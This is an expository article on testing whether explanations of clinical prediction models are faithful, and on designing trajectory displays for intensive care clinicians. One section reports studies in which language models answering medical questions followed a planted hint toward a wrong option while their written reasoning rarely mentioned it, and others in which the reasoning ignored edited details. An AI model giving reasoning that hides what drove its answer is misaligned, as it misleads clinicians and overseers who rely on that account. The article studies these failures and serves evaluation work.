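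People can also infer too much from a readable model. Markus and colleagues found that refitting prediction models could change which variables the models included, and even whether a variable appeared to raise or lower the risk. They warn against treating such variables as causes. A doctor who saw only one version of the model might find its weights convincing. Developers can guard against this by refitting the model on different samples of patients and showing clinicians which weights keep their sign.

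No design can adjust for unrecorded frailty, but a doctor who reads the state definitions can notice that none includes it, and the hospital can start recording it.

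## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A hospital may still use a model that nobody can interpret, because it predicts better or because part of an otherwise interpretable design is a neural network. Developers then usually add a post hoc explanation, and safety engineers have used such explanations as evidence in a safety case for a model that advises on ventilated patients. An explanation is evidence about a model only if it is faithful to how the model works, which developers can test before any clinician sees the explanation.

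### How the main methods work

Most explanation methods score how much each input contributed to one prediction. Shapley values are one such score. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In a clinical model, the payoff is the change in predicted risk and the players are the patient's measurements. SHAP is a popular family of programs for estimating Shapley values.

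Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 20% with high lactate alone, 30% with low blood pressure alone and 60% with both. The patient with pneumonia has both, so the rise of 50 percentage points must be divided between them. Adding lactate first raises the predicted risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Adding it after blood pressure raises the predicted risk by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so lactate gets 20 points. Blood pressure contributes 20 points when added first and 40 when added second, so it gets 30, and the two values add up to the full rise of 50.

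Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the general formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $f_S$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation takes over a million predictions, so most programs use only a sample of the groups. LIME, another common method, creates many altered copies of the patient's data, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum that is most accurate for the copies closest to the original.

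The 20 points for lactate do not mean that lactate causes 20 points of risk. A treatment that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring oxygen to the tissues might not save any patients. The 20 points also do not show how much the prediction would change with a new result. If this patient's lactate returned to normal, the prediction would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. This is because the model adds 20 points of risk when both signs are present, and the Shapley calculation splits those points equally between the signs without showing that they came from the combination. Explanations of treatments are even easier to misread. If a model has learned that patients on vasopressors often die, a faithful explanation will show the drug raising the predicted risk, and a doctor may conclude that the drug is harmful.

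Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output, meaning how much the prediction changes when one input changes very slightly. A slope at a single point can mislead, because a model that already predicts a 99% risk will barely react to more lactate. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a reference patient $r$, moves in small equal steps towards the real patient $x$, and averages the slopes it meets on the way. The score for input $i$ is that average multiplied by the total change in the input:

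$$G_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\,dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to input $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the reference patient to 1 at the real one.

If lactate $x$ and blood pressure $y$ each run from 0 (normal) to 1 (abnormal), the formula $10 + 10x + 20y + 20xy$ reproduces the four risks in the example. Integrated gradients assigns $\int_0^1 (10+20t)\,dt = 20$ points to lactate and 30 to blood pressure, the same as the Shapley values. In more complicated models, the two methods can give different values.

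Many networks for patient records use attention, which computes a weight for each earlier event and then takes a weighted average. Developers can display these weights with almost no extra work. But a large weight doesn't show whether the event raised or lowered the predicted risk, and later layers may not use information from that event. One refinement combines the attention weights with gradients. Fan and colleagues call it Chefer, after the researcher who proposed it.

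Other methods examine the latent state. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something a doctor can name, such as kidney failure, from the latent state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the clinical model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the latent state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) turned latent states of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, only 16 of which could be active at once. The feature that best predicted death responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also to a high white cell count. Somebody still has to name each feature by looking at the events that activate it, and the name can be wrong.

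### Why patient records are difficult to explain

Many measurements in a record carry nearly the same information. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* warns that Shapley values divide credit among such measurements arbitrarily. For example, if a model uses two nearly identical lactate readings, each may get 10 points when a single reading would have gotten 20, and a chart of the top factors may then rank lactate below something less important. The article recommends grouping related measurements before explaining the model's prediction.

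Every score also depends on a baseline. The 50 points in the example measure how far the patient's risk rises above that of a patient with neither sign, but a developer could equally use the average intensive care patient, whose risk might be 25%, as the baseline. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* ran SHAP repeatedly on a breast radiotherapy model, using different random groups of 30 comparison patients. The resulting rankings of factors had an average correlation of 0.59, and two lists of the ten most important factors typically shared only about six.

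SHAP and LIME create artificial patients, some of whom could not exist. They might combine a normal blood pressure with the vasopressor dose and organ failure of a patient in deep shock. The model has no training data on such patients, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research showing that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a biased model that shows no bias on artificial inputs, which makes the explanation look harmless.

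Removing a measurement can also skew the prediction. The earlier pneumonia model gave patients without a urea result a lower risk, so deleting a dangerous result in a model like that could make a very sick patient look well.

Explanations can also be unreliable when a model makes repeated predictions over time. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to a network that predicts circulatory failure. The network uses 231 measurements and makes a new prediction every five minutes for up to seven days. For each prediction, many of the methods produce a chart that scores every measurement at every time, with more than 465,000 scores for a full seven days. In the two patients that Yadav and Subbian examined, charts for predictions five minutes apart looked very different, although both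 patients were in circulatory failure at both times. Some methods also assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction, which must be wrong because the network had no access to them.

Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn which inputs to hide while penalising abrupt changes over time, because these methods produce smoother charts. But the penalty tends to make the chart smooth even if the model's behaviour changes abruptly, so smoothness is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

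### Remove the important inputs

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that matter, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and removing all the others should change it very little. Researchers call the first change comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk, which falls to 25% without the supposedly important inputs and to 55% with only those inputs. The comprehensiveness is 35 points and the sufficiency is 5, which is a good result. An explanation fails if removing randomly chosen inputs has as much effect as removing the supposedly important ones.

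Fan and colleagues ran this test on three networks and three prediction tasks, using records from MIMIC-IV. LIME did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine combinations, and so did DeepLIFT, a faster method related to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and SHAP beat random highlighting every time. Chefer, which works only on networks with attention, beat integrated gradients in four of six combinations and ran about 15 times faster. SHAP would have taken about 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task.

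The test requires deciding what to put in place of the missing values. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used three methods: deleting the reading, replacing it with the median for all patients, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading. Deletion makes it look as if the reading was never taken. The median can give a patient in shock a normal lactate. The nearest reading is the most realistic, and Yeo and colleagues relied on it most, but it changes very little if the patient's lactate was steady. Developers should report results from at least two of these methods, because an explanation that passes with only one may have passed because of how the values were replaced.

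The table shows some of their results for two networks that predict outcomes in intensive care. The faithfulness score measures how much predictions change as the top-ranked readings are replaced. The plausibility score measures how well the top-ranked readings match signs of severe organ failure. A plausibility score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Faithfulness, pretrained transformer | Plausibility, pretrained transformer | Faithfulness, STraTS | Plausibility, STraTS |
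|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues' sparse autoencoder | 0.076 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| WinIT | 0.030 | 0.611 | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.502 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

The new sparse autoencoder was the most faithful method on four of the five networks in the study, but on STraTS it was far behind integrated gradients. A developer therefore cannot choose a method just because it worked on another model. WinIT, which scores readings by removing them over windows of time, was the most plausible of these methods on both networks but much less faithful than integrated gradients. Doctors who judged the methods by whether their charts made medical sense would probably have preferred WinIT. DynaMask, one of the smooth methods that Yadav and Subbian recommend, was less faithful than integrated gradients on all five networks.

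Developers can remove features from a latent state in the same way. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a measure of clotting time called the INR. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off features that seemed to represent a high INR, expecting this to weaken warfarin's effect in the model's simulated patients. In three of four experiments, this changed the effect more than switching off randomly chosen features did on average, but the change was always within the range that random features produced. The features may represent a high INR, but these experiments did not confirm it.

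Another test measured whether the features were enough to predict death from the first 48 hours of a stay. On MIMIC-IV, the features reached an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original latent state and 0.864 for a simple count of the events in the record. Explaining that model through its features would therefore have left out information that was useful for predicting death. On a second database, eICU, the loss was small (0.871 against 0.880). With data from the whole stay, the features looked better than the latent state, but records from the end of a stay include entries, such as comfort-care orders, that reveal which patients are about to die.

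### Randomise the weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation of the network should change completely if a developer replaces the weights with random numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check and a related one, in which the developer retrains the network on shuffled outcomes. It treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still produce explanations that don't help users.

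In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran the weight check on 12 methods that highlight parts of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They took a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and randomised its layers one at a time. For most methods, the highlighting lost nearly all resemblance to the original. Three gradient methods (saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation) still produced somewhat similar highlighting after every layer was random, so their highlighting partly reflects something other than what the network learned, probably the shape of the heartbeat.

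Features in a latent state need this check too, and most of the evidence so far comes from language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often scored about as well for interpretability on random networks as on trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

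*SAEBench* (2025) reports a clearer difference for probes, which were 94% accurate on a trained language model and 84% on a random one. That supports the use of probes, but also means a probe can reach 84% on an untrained network. A developer who reports that a probe finds kidney failure in the latent state with 84% accuracy should run the same probe on a randomised copy of the model.

### Retrain with new seeds

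Training starts from random numbers, which programmers control with a seed. Arends and colleagues trained networks for nine ECG diagnoses, using ten different seeds for each. The networks were accurate, with a mean AUC above 0.95 for every diagnosis, but for most explanation methods, the average correlation between different networks' explanations of the same ECG was only 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, but because it partly ignores the weights, some of that consistency may have nothing to do with the model.

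Inconsistent explanations of two equally accurate networks may both be true, because the networks may rely on different evidence. A developer can explain the same model twice to check whether the explanation method itself adds variation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) applies this logic to models that report important genes. SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, so any variation comes from differences between models, while LIME adds random variation. Whatever the source, inconsistent explanations are a problem for a safety case that argues that the model relies on lactate if the hospital plans to retrain the model every year.

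The features that sparse autoencoders learn vary a lot between training runs. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs with three random seeds, only 21% of the features recurred. Yeo and colleagues used a design that ties each feature to a few measurements and time periods, and found that matching features shared 77% of their measurements after retraining. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show how much the stricter design helped.

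Simpler data can give stable explanations. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* reports that, in two small diabetes datasets, the SHAP rankings of the top five factors barely changed between training samples, with average rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. Glucose and body mass index were always the top two. A few dominant, well-known factors are much easier to rank than thousands of readings from intensive care.

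### Compare methods

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Markus and colleagues saw this in real health records. In the ECG study, correlations between methods from different mathematical families were uniformly low, and a developer who tried only one method would not have noticed the disagreement. Developers have no good way to settle such disagreements. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research in which practitioners resolved them with improvised rules of thumb.

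Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence when the methods are similar. The results of two methods used on ECGs had a correlation of 0.96, but one was a smoothed version of integrated gradients and the other used very similar calculations, so their errors would probably be the same. A developer should compare methods that work differently, such as a gradient method and one that removes inputs, and test the model directly wherever they disagree. If SHAP ranks lactate first and integrated gradients ranks it ninth, the developer can vary lactate over realistic values for a sample of patients and see how the prediction changes.

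An explanation method's own quality measure may not reveal a problem. LIME reports how closely its simple formula fits the model for inputs close to the patient's. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, that fit stayed almost constant while the scores for individual inputs changed.

### Use simulated patients with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what a network trained on hospital records has learned, so a developer cannot tell whether an explanation of it is correct. Simulated patients can provide a known answer to check against. For example, a developer could generate 10,000 patients whose risk of death depends only on blood pressure and lactate over the last six hours. Heart rate would rise whenever blood pressure fell but have no effect on death. If a model ignores heart rate, an explanation that ranks heart rate first fails the test.

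The developer has to check that the model ignores heart rate. A network trained on these patients might have learned to use heart rate as a substitute for blood pressure, in which case an explanation that cites heart rate would be right and the problem would be in the model. The developer can test for this by changing heart rate alone and seeing whether the prediction changes. Writing the model by hand, as with the formula for lactate and blood pressure above, is safer still because its workings are then known exactly.

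Developers can also test an explanation method by planting an error in the training data. They could add a fake ward code to the training records of nearly every patient who died, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks the code among the most important inputs. If a method misses a large planted error, a safety case should not rely on it to find subtle real ones. A method that passes may still fail on real records, which are messier than simulated ones.

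### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. The text reads like a doctor's notes, so people can easily mistake it for a record of how the model reached its answer. Developers can test it with the same methods they use for other explanations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in existing ways of grading such reasoning.

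*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words in the question, one quotation at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

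Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was often a rationalisation after the fact, partly because removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals. An exam question may also contain several clues that each point to the right answer, so a model that uses all of them could still answer correctly after any one is removed.

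Another of their experiments is more convincing because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer. They added a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who read the reasoning would usually have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that a hint had prompted it.

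Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical details in the questions they gave models. They changed one question, for example, from preventing acute mountain sickness to preventing the chronic form. One model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits left the answer unchanged, and the new detail never appeared in the reasoning.

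However, an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, and good reasoning may leave out a detail that makes no difference. Most of the models were also small open ones, far weaker than current systems. The model with the lowest rate, 26%, was also the least accurate, answering 24% of questions correctly, so a low rate does not indicate good reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is more direct evidence that these models did not depend on it.

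Some systems use a language model to describe the scores from another method, such as SHAP. The description may be unfaithful to the scores, which may themselves be unfaithful to the clinical model. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits such a description into single claims and checks each one. A developer could check a summary of a septic patient in the same way. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source, even one that doesn't reflect the prediction. When they removed the written labels from their features, descriptions based on the features were no longer clearly better than those based on ordinary scores.

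### Tracing rules instead of explaining afterwards

A system that follows explicit rules can record each rule when applying it. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, October 2026) describes such a system. An existing program scores how well a patient's record fits dengue, malaria and influenza. The new system applies rules to those scores and records the facts, the rule, the conclusion and the reason. For instance, it recommends a dengue test only if the relevant evidence is missing from the patient's record and a list written in advance allows that test for dengue.

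The record describes the rules that produced the recommendation, so it is much more likely to be faithful to the model than a chart from a separate method. It is still incomplete, because some steps list at most eight findings and the record doesn't explain the disease scores.

Das and colleagues produced 33,867 traces for 11,289 patients. To test their checking program, they planted 450 faults of five kinds in 90 traces, including false facts about the patient and rules that do not exist. The program caught all 450 and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. But it was built to detect these five kinds of fault, and it would miss a medically wrong rule that the system had applied correctly.

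Another experiment shows how much the handling of missing data can matter. The system distinguishes a finding that nobody measured from one that the record describes only partly. When the researchers treated partly described and inactive findings as missing, the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces, and ten recommendations for urgent review disappeared. In all ten, the record partly described haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can warn of severe dengue. Once this finding counted as missing, the warning rule no longer applied, and the system suggested rest and drinking fluids instead. Because the rules were explicit, the researchers could trace every changed recommendation to its cause.

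Das and colleagues claim only that people can audit the system's structure. They write that clinical correctness and usefulness need separate evaluation. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the system's recommendations but not the rest of its medical knowledge.

In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), giving a language model structured rules instead of a list of danger signs raised its recall, the share of true cases it catches, from 0.565 to 0.837. A version that also recorded which rules applied had a recall of 0.810, a difference that could be due to chance. Recording the rules therefore lets reviewers audit the model with little or no loss of recall, but this version still misses almost one true case in five.

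## Designing the trajectory summary that clinicians read

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless on a ward. The doctors treating the patient with pneumonia may have only a minute or two to look at a screen at 14:00. In that time they would read a trajectory summary, which shows the patient's course so far and the course the model predicts. It could help clinicians in several ways, but there is little evidence for most of them.

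| Possible gain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change early | Measured indirectly | Fewer premature infants died when staff could see a changing risk score |
| Comparing the model with one's own view | Reported by clinicians | Screen recordings also show senior clinicians checking the details |
| Choosing the next test | Reported by clinicians | Six clinicians liked a ranked list of tests |
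| Choosing the next dose | Reported by clinicians | Explanations made advice seem more useful but hardly changed how often clinicians followed it |
| Explaining a plan to a patient | Reported by clinicians | A nurse expected a risk curve to help at follow-up visits |
| Seeing that the model lacks similar cases | Only proposed | Clinicians have seen such counts, but researchers did not test whether they noticed thin data |

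### What clinicians ask for

In 2019 Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care and emergency clinicians what they wanted from model explanations. The clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their own decisions, and they wanted to know when a model was likely to perform poorly.

Clinicians who already work with a model have more specific complaints. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic Sepsis Module, a risk score built into a common American record system. An emergency doctor said the score usually ran three to four hours behind the staff, so alerts arrived for patients already on treatment. The nurse or doctor still had to respond to the alert. The software explained the score with a percentage for each factor, but only one of the six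 knew the explanation was there. Most ignored the score because they could not tell what to do about a high or low number.

Mingels (2026) found similar views among Dutch clinicians in a reanalysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians cared more about how to act on an output within their normal work than about technical transparency, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. A screen filled with the model's accuracy and architecture therefore probably won't address clinicians' main concern.

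However, giving clinicians what they ask for can weaken the safety case. Developers who add "start a vasopressor" to a forecast of low blood pressure turn the forecast into a treatment claim, which they may be unable to support. Suggesting a test is a reasonable compromise, since a blood test is usually much less dangerous than a wrong dose.

### How intensive care clinicians use dosing advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a version of the AI Clinician that the research team had retrained on newer records. Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four real patient cases. They had no advice for the first case, a written recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a chart of the measurements behind it for the third, and a recommendation with a chart comparing five possible doses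 for the fourth. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what doctors most often did.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than as text alone. But they made the same choice as the model about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% with no advice. They also found the cases harder with the dose comparison than with no AI. The versions always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of these differences. The sample of 24 people was also too small to rule out a modest effect on choices.

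Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the model throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, taking some parts of the advice and leaving others. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours for a response. Others accepted the choice of treatment but rejected the amount. The model sometimes suggested 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her".

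Given these habits, the display should show fluids and vasopressors separately so that clinicians can consider each on its own. Doses should come in amounts that doctors order. Clinicians were happy to review a stable patient every four hours, but several would not commit to a risky treatment for that long, so the display has to update sooner.

More seriously, the chart of measurements showed how the model had grouped the patient, but not why it recommended one dose over another. The researchers had trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 states and used SHAP to show which measurements placed the patient in that state. One clinician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, could find no reason, and rejected the advice. A better chart would have compared the two treatments directly.

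Eleven of the clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside before deciding. They might raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. The model had no access to either result. Its advice could still be useful if a disagreement prompted the doctor to do one of these tests.

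### Showing the past and the likely future

Zhang and colleagues designed the SepsisLab prototype in response to the complaints about the Epic score. Its chart shows the patient's past risk of sepsis as a solid line, the predicted risk over the next few hours as a dashed line, and the uncertainty as a grey band. A list beside the chart gives the laboratory tests most likely to narrow that band.

To calculate the band, the program fills in each missing result with many plausible values and measures how much the predictions vary. Call this spread $U$. For each missing test $i$, it then tries $K = 500$ possible results, calculates the remaining spread $U_{i,k}$ for each, and recommends the test with the largest average reduction:

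$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left( U - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{i,k} \right)$$

Suppose the spread is 12 percentage points and would fall, on average, to 7 with a lactate result or to 11 with a white cell count. Lactate then goes to the top of the list. In old records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected.

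All six clinicians liked the forecast and the list of tests, and several said the system felt less like a rival. But their own complaints had shaped the design, and the researchers recorded their opinions, not their decisions.

The grey band measures only the uncertainty from missing test results, though a doctor might assume it covers more. If a patient has a full set of results but is unlike anyone in the training data, the band can be narrow while the forecast is badly wrong. A screen for treatment decisions needs a separate warning for such patients.

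*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller display, AICare, with 16 clinicians and trainees in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare plots the predicted risk at each visit, such as a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year. Users can lay measurements over the curve, with larger markers for those that influence the prediction more. They can also read a list of risk factors, a summary written by a language model, and a comparison with other patients. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same records.

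The risk curve was the most popular part, with an average usefulness rating of 83 out of 100. Participants reported a lower mental workload with AICare, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Overall usability was mediocre, at 64 out of 100. Four participants found the chart messy or overwhelming when it showed several measurements together, and a chief physician called the written summary "boilerplate".

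Screen recordings of 12 participants give some evidence that clinicians used the display to check the model. The nine senior clinicians hovered over points on the curve to read exact values more than three times as often as the three juniors. But three people are too few to represent junior clinicians, and hovering does not show that anyone found an error. A doctor who compares the markers with clinical knowledge also may not be checking the model's real reasons, because the importance scores came from attention weights, which may not reflect those reasons.

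Other displays focus more on comparing patients. *Deep hierarchical subtyping of multi-organ systemic sclerosis trajectories* proposes one for systemic sclerosis, a disease that scars the skin and internal organs. The display shows the patient's predicted path next to the paths of the most similar earlier patients, along with their test results and affected organs. Doctors can then judge whether these patients really are similar, which is much easier than judging a position in a latent state.

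Feng and colleagues cite TrajVis, a web-based tool that displays the trajectories of patients with chronic kidney disease, as an example of how pictures can make complex models interpretable. A clear picture of a model's output may help a doctor follow the forecast, but it leaves the model as opaque as before.

*Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, a review that covers TrajVis, also describes the Anemia Control Model, which uses a neural network to suggest doses of an anaemia drug for dialysis patients. The model seems to have helped patients without being readable. When three clinics used it for 752 patients, they gave less of the drug and haemoglobin levels fluctuated less. However, the review does not describe this as a randomised comparison, and staff could check the effect of each dose with a routine blood test.

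### Trials of displays that show risk over time

The best evidence that a trajectory display can save lives comes from neonatal intensive care. *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial in infants with very low birth weight (under 1,500 g). In the early stages of sepsis, a premature infant's heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows down. A logistic regression converted these signs into a probability of sepsis in the next 24 hours.

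The trial compared infants whose staff could see this changing risk with infants on standard monitoring alone. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, an account by members of the trial team, says that the display was the only intervention, with no alarms, thresholds or required responses.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports mortality of 8.1% with the display and 10.2% without it, or about one fewer death for every 48 infants. Among infants who developed an infection, mortality was 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without it. This second comparison is less reliable because the display may have influenced which infections staff looked for and found.

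The trial supports showing staff a risk that changes over time, but it doesn't show that interpretability caused the benefit. The model was fairly simple, and an engineer could have read it. However, the researchers randomised whether staff saw the score at all, so staff treating the control infants saw neither the forecast nor the curve. An opaque model with equally good forecasts might have saved as many lives. To measure the effect of interpretability, a trial would have to give staff the same forecast in both groups and show the reasons for it in only one.

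Trials on hospital wards have the same limitation. The protocol *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* randomises the rooms of an 85-bed cardiology ward. In some rooms, staff see each patient's risk score, record it and mention it on rounds, while in the others they do none of this. Any difference between the groups could come from the discussion on rounds as easily as from the display.

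*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a protocol that randomizes whole hospital units, because clinicians move between patients and could carry the information with them. In some control units the model runs silently, which helps separate the effect of telling clinicians about a risk from other changes in care. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial in which groups of patients switch at different times to a system with advisory alerts. Both designs test whether a warning helps, but neither compares a readable warning with an unreadable one.

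Non-randomised studies are even harder to interpret. In *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, Spaeder, Lee and colleagues observed fewer cardiac arrests in a children's intensive care unit after it introduced a risk display, but the fall was not statistically significant. Even a significant fall could have come from other changes in the unit over the same period.

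### Why preference is not benefit

Clinicians can like an explanation that doesn't help their patients. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians to compare three ways of explaining whether a COVID-19 patient needed to be in hospital: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around the individual patient, and a Bayesian network, which is an interpretable model that shows how probabilities depend on one another.

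SHAP was the favourite. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their ratings and emergency doctors in 44% of theirs. Some emergency doctors preferred the tree, and one said it resembled the flowcharts they already had in mind. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on a tree.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The study cannot show that the explanations caused this, because nobody saw the predictions without explanations. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. But the clinicians'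 ratings for clarity and usefulness clearly did not mean that they could tell good predictions from bad ones.

The Bayesian network got the lowest ratings, although it was the only one of the three interpretable by design. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that it was poorly presented or that the clinicians had too little training. Either way, a doctor with twenty seconds may not be able to understand a model that a safety reviewer can read in an afternoon. Developers can give the reviewer the full structure and the doctor a much simpler summary, as long as the summary is faithful.

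Clinicians' confidence is an equally poor measure of benefit. AICare's users became significantly more confident in their assessments but not significantly more accurate. Trust can also influence designers' choices. Zhang and colleagues chose a shaded band to show uncertainty in SepsisLab, partly because earlier research had found that people trust such bands, although other displays had led to more accurate judgements of risk. They reasoned that doctors needed only a sense of relative risk, but for dosing decisions, designers should put accurate judgement before trust.

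Preferences also depend on the reader. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, says that people standing in for patients were more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. A hospital might therefore use a different summary when discussing a plan with a patient, but a patient who is satisfied with the explanation may not have understood the plan.

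A trajectory summary should appear where staff already look, as the neonatal score did, because staff may stop opening a separate program even when its output is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a language-model assistant in an emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, and the odds that a doctor would open the assistant fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift.

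### A screen for the patient with pneumonia

The following screen applies these findings to the patient with pneumonia at 14:00. All the values are invented.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Past course | Mean arterial pressure of 71 at 10:00, 66 at 12:00 and 58 at 14:00. Lactate of 4.0 at 10:00 and 3.8 at 14:00. Two litres of fluid so far and no vasopressor. |
| Forecast | Pressure at 18:00 if staff treat the patient as they usually treat similar patients: 63 mmHg, with an 80% range of 54 to 72. |
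| Drivers | With a steady pressure since 10:00, the forecast would be 70. With a normal lactate, it would be 65. |
| Not known to the model | Response to raising the legs, general appearance, frailty and the patient's wishes. |

The summary starts with the patient's past course because doctors can check it against what they know. It shows each real measurement as a dot and leaves gaps visible, so nobody mistakes a line drawn between two readings for data. To avoid the clutter that AICare's users complained about, it shows only blood pressure at first and adds lactate and other measurements when the doctor selects them.

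The forecast has to state what treatment it assumes. Many similar patients in the records got a vasopressor, so a predicted pressure of 63 does not mean this patient will reach 63 without one. The range should include uncertainty about the model as well as about missing tests. Developers can check it on held-out patients, about 80% of whom should have a later pressure inside their range. They should repeat the check for the sickest patients, whose ranges can be much too narrow even when the overall figure is close to 80%.

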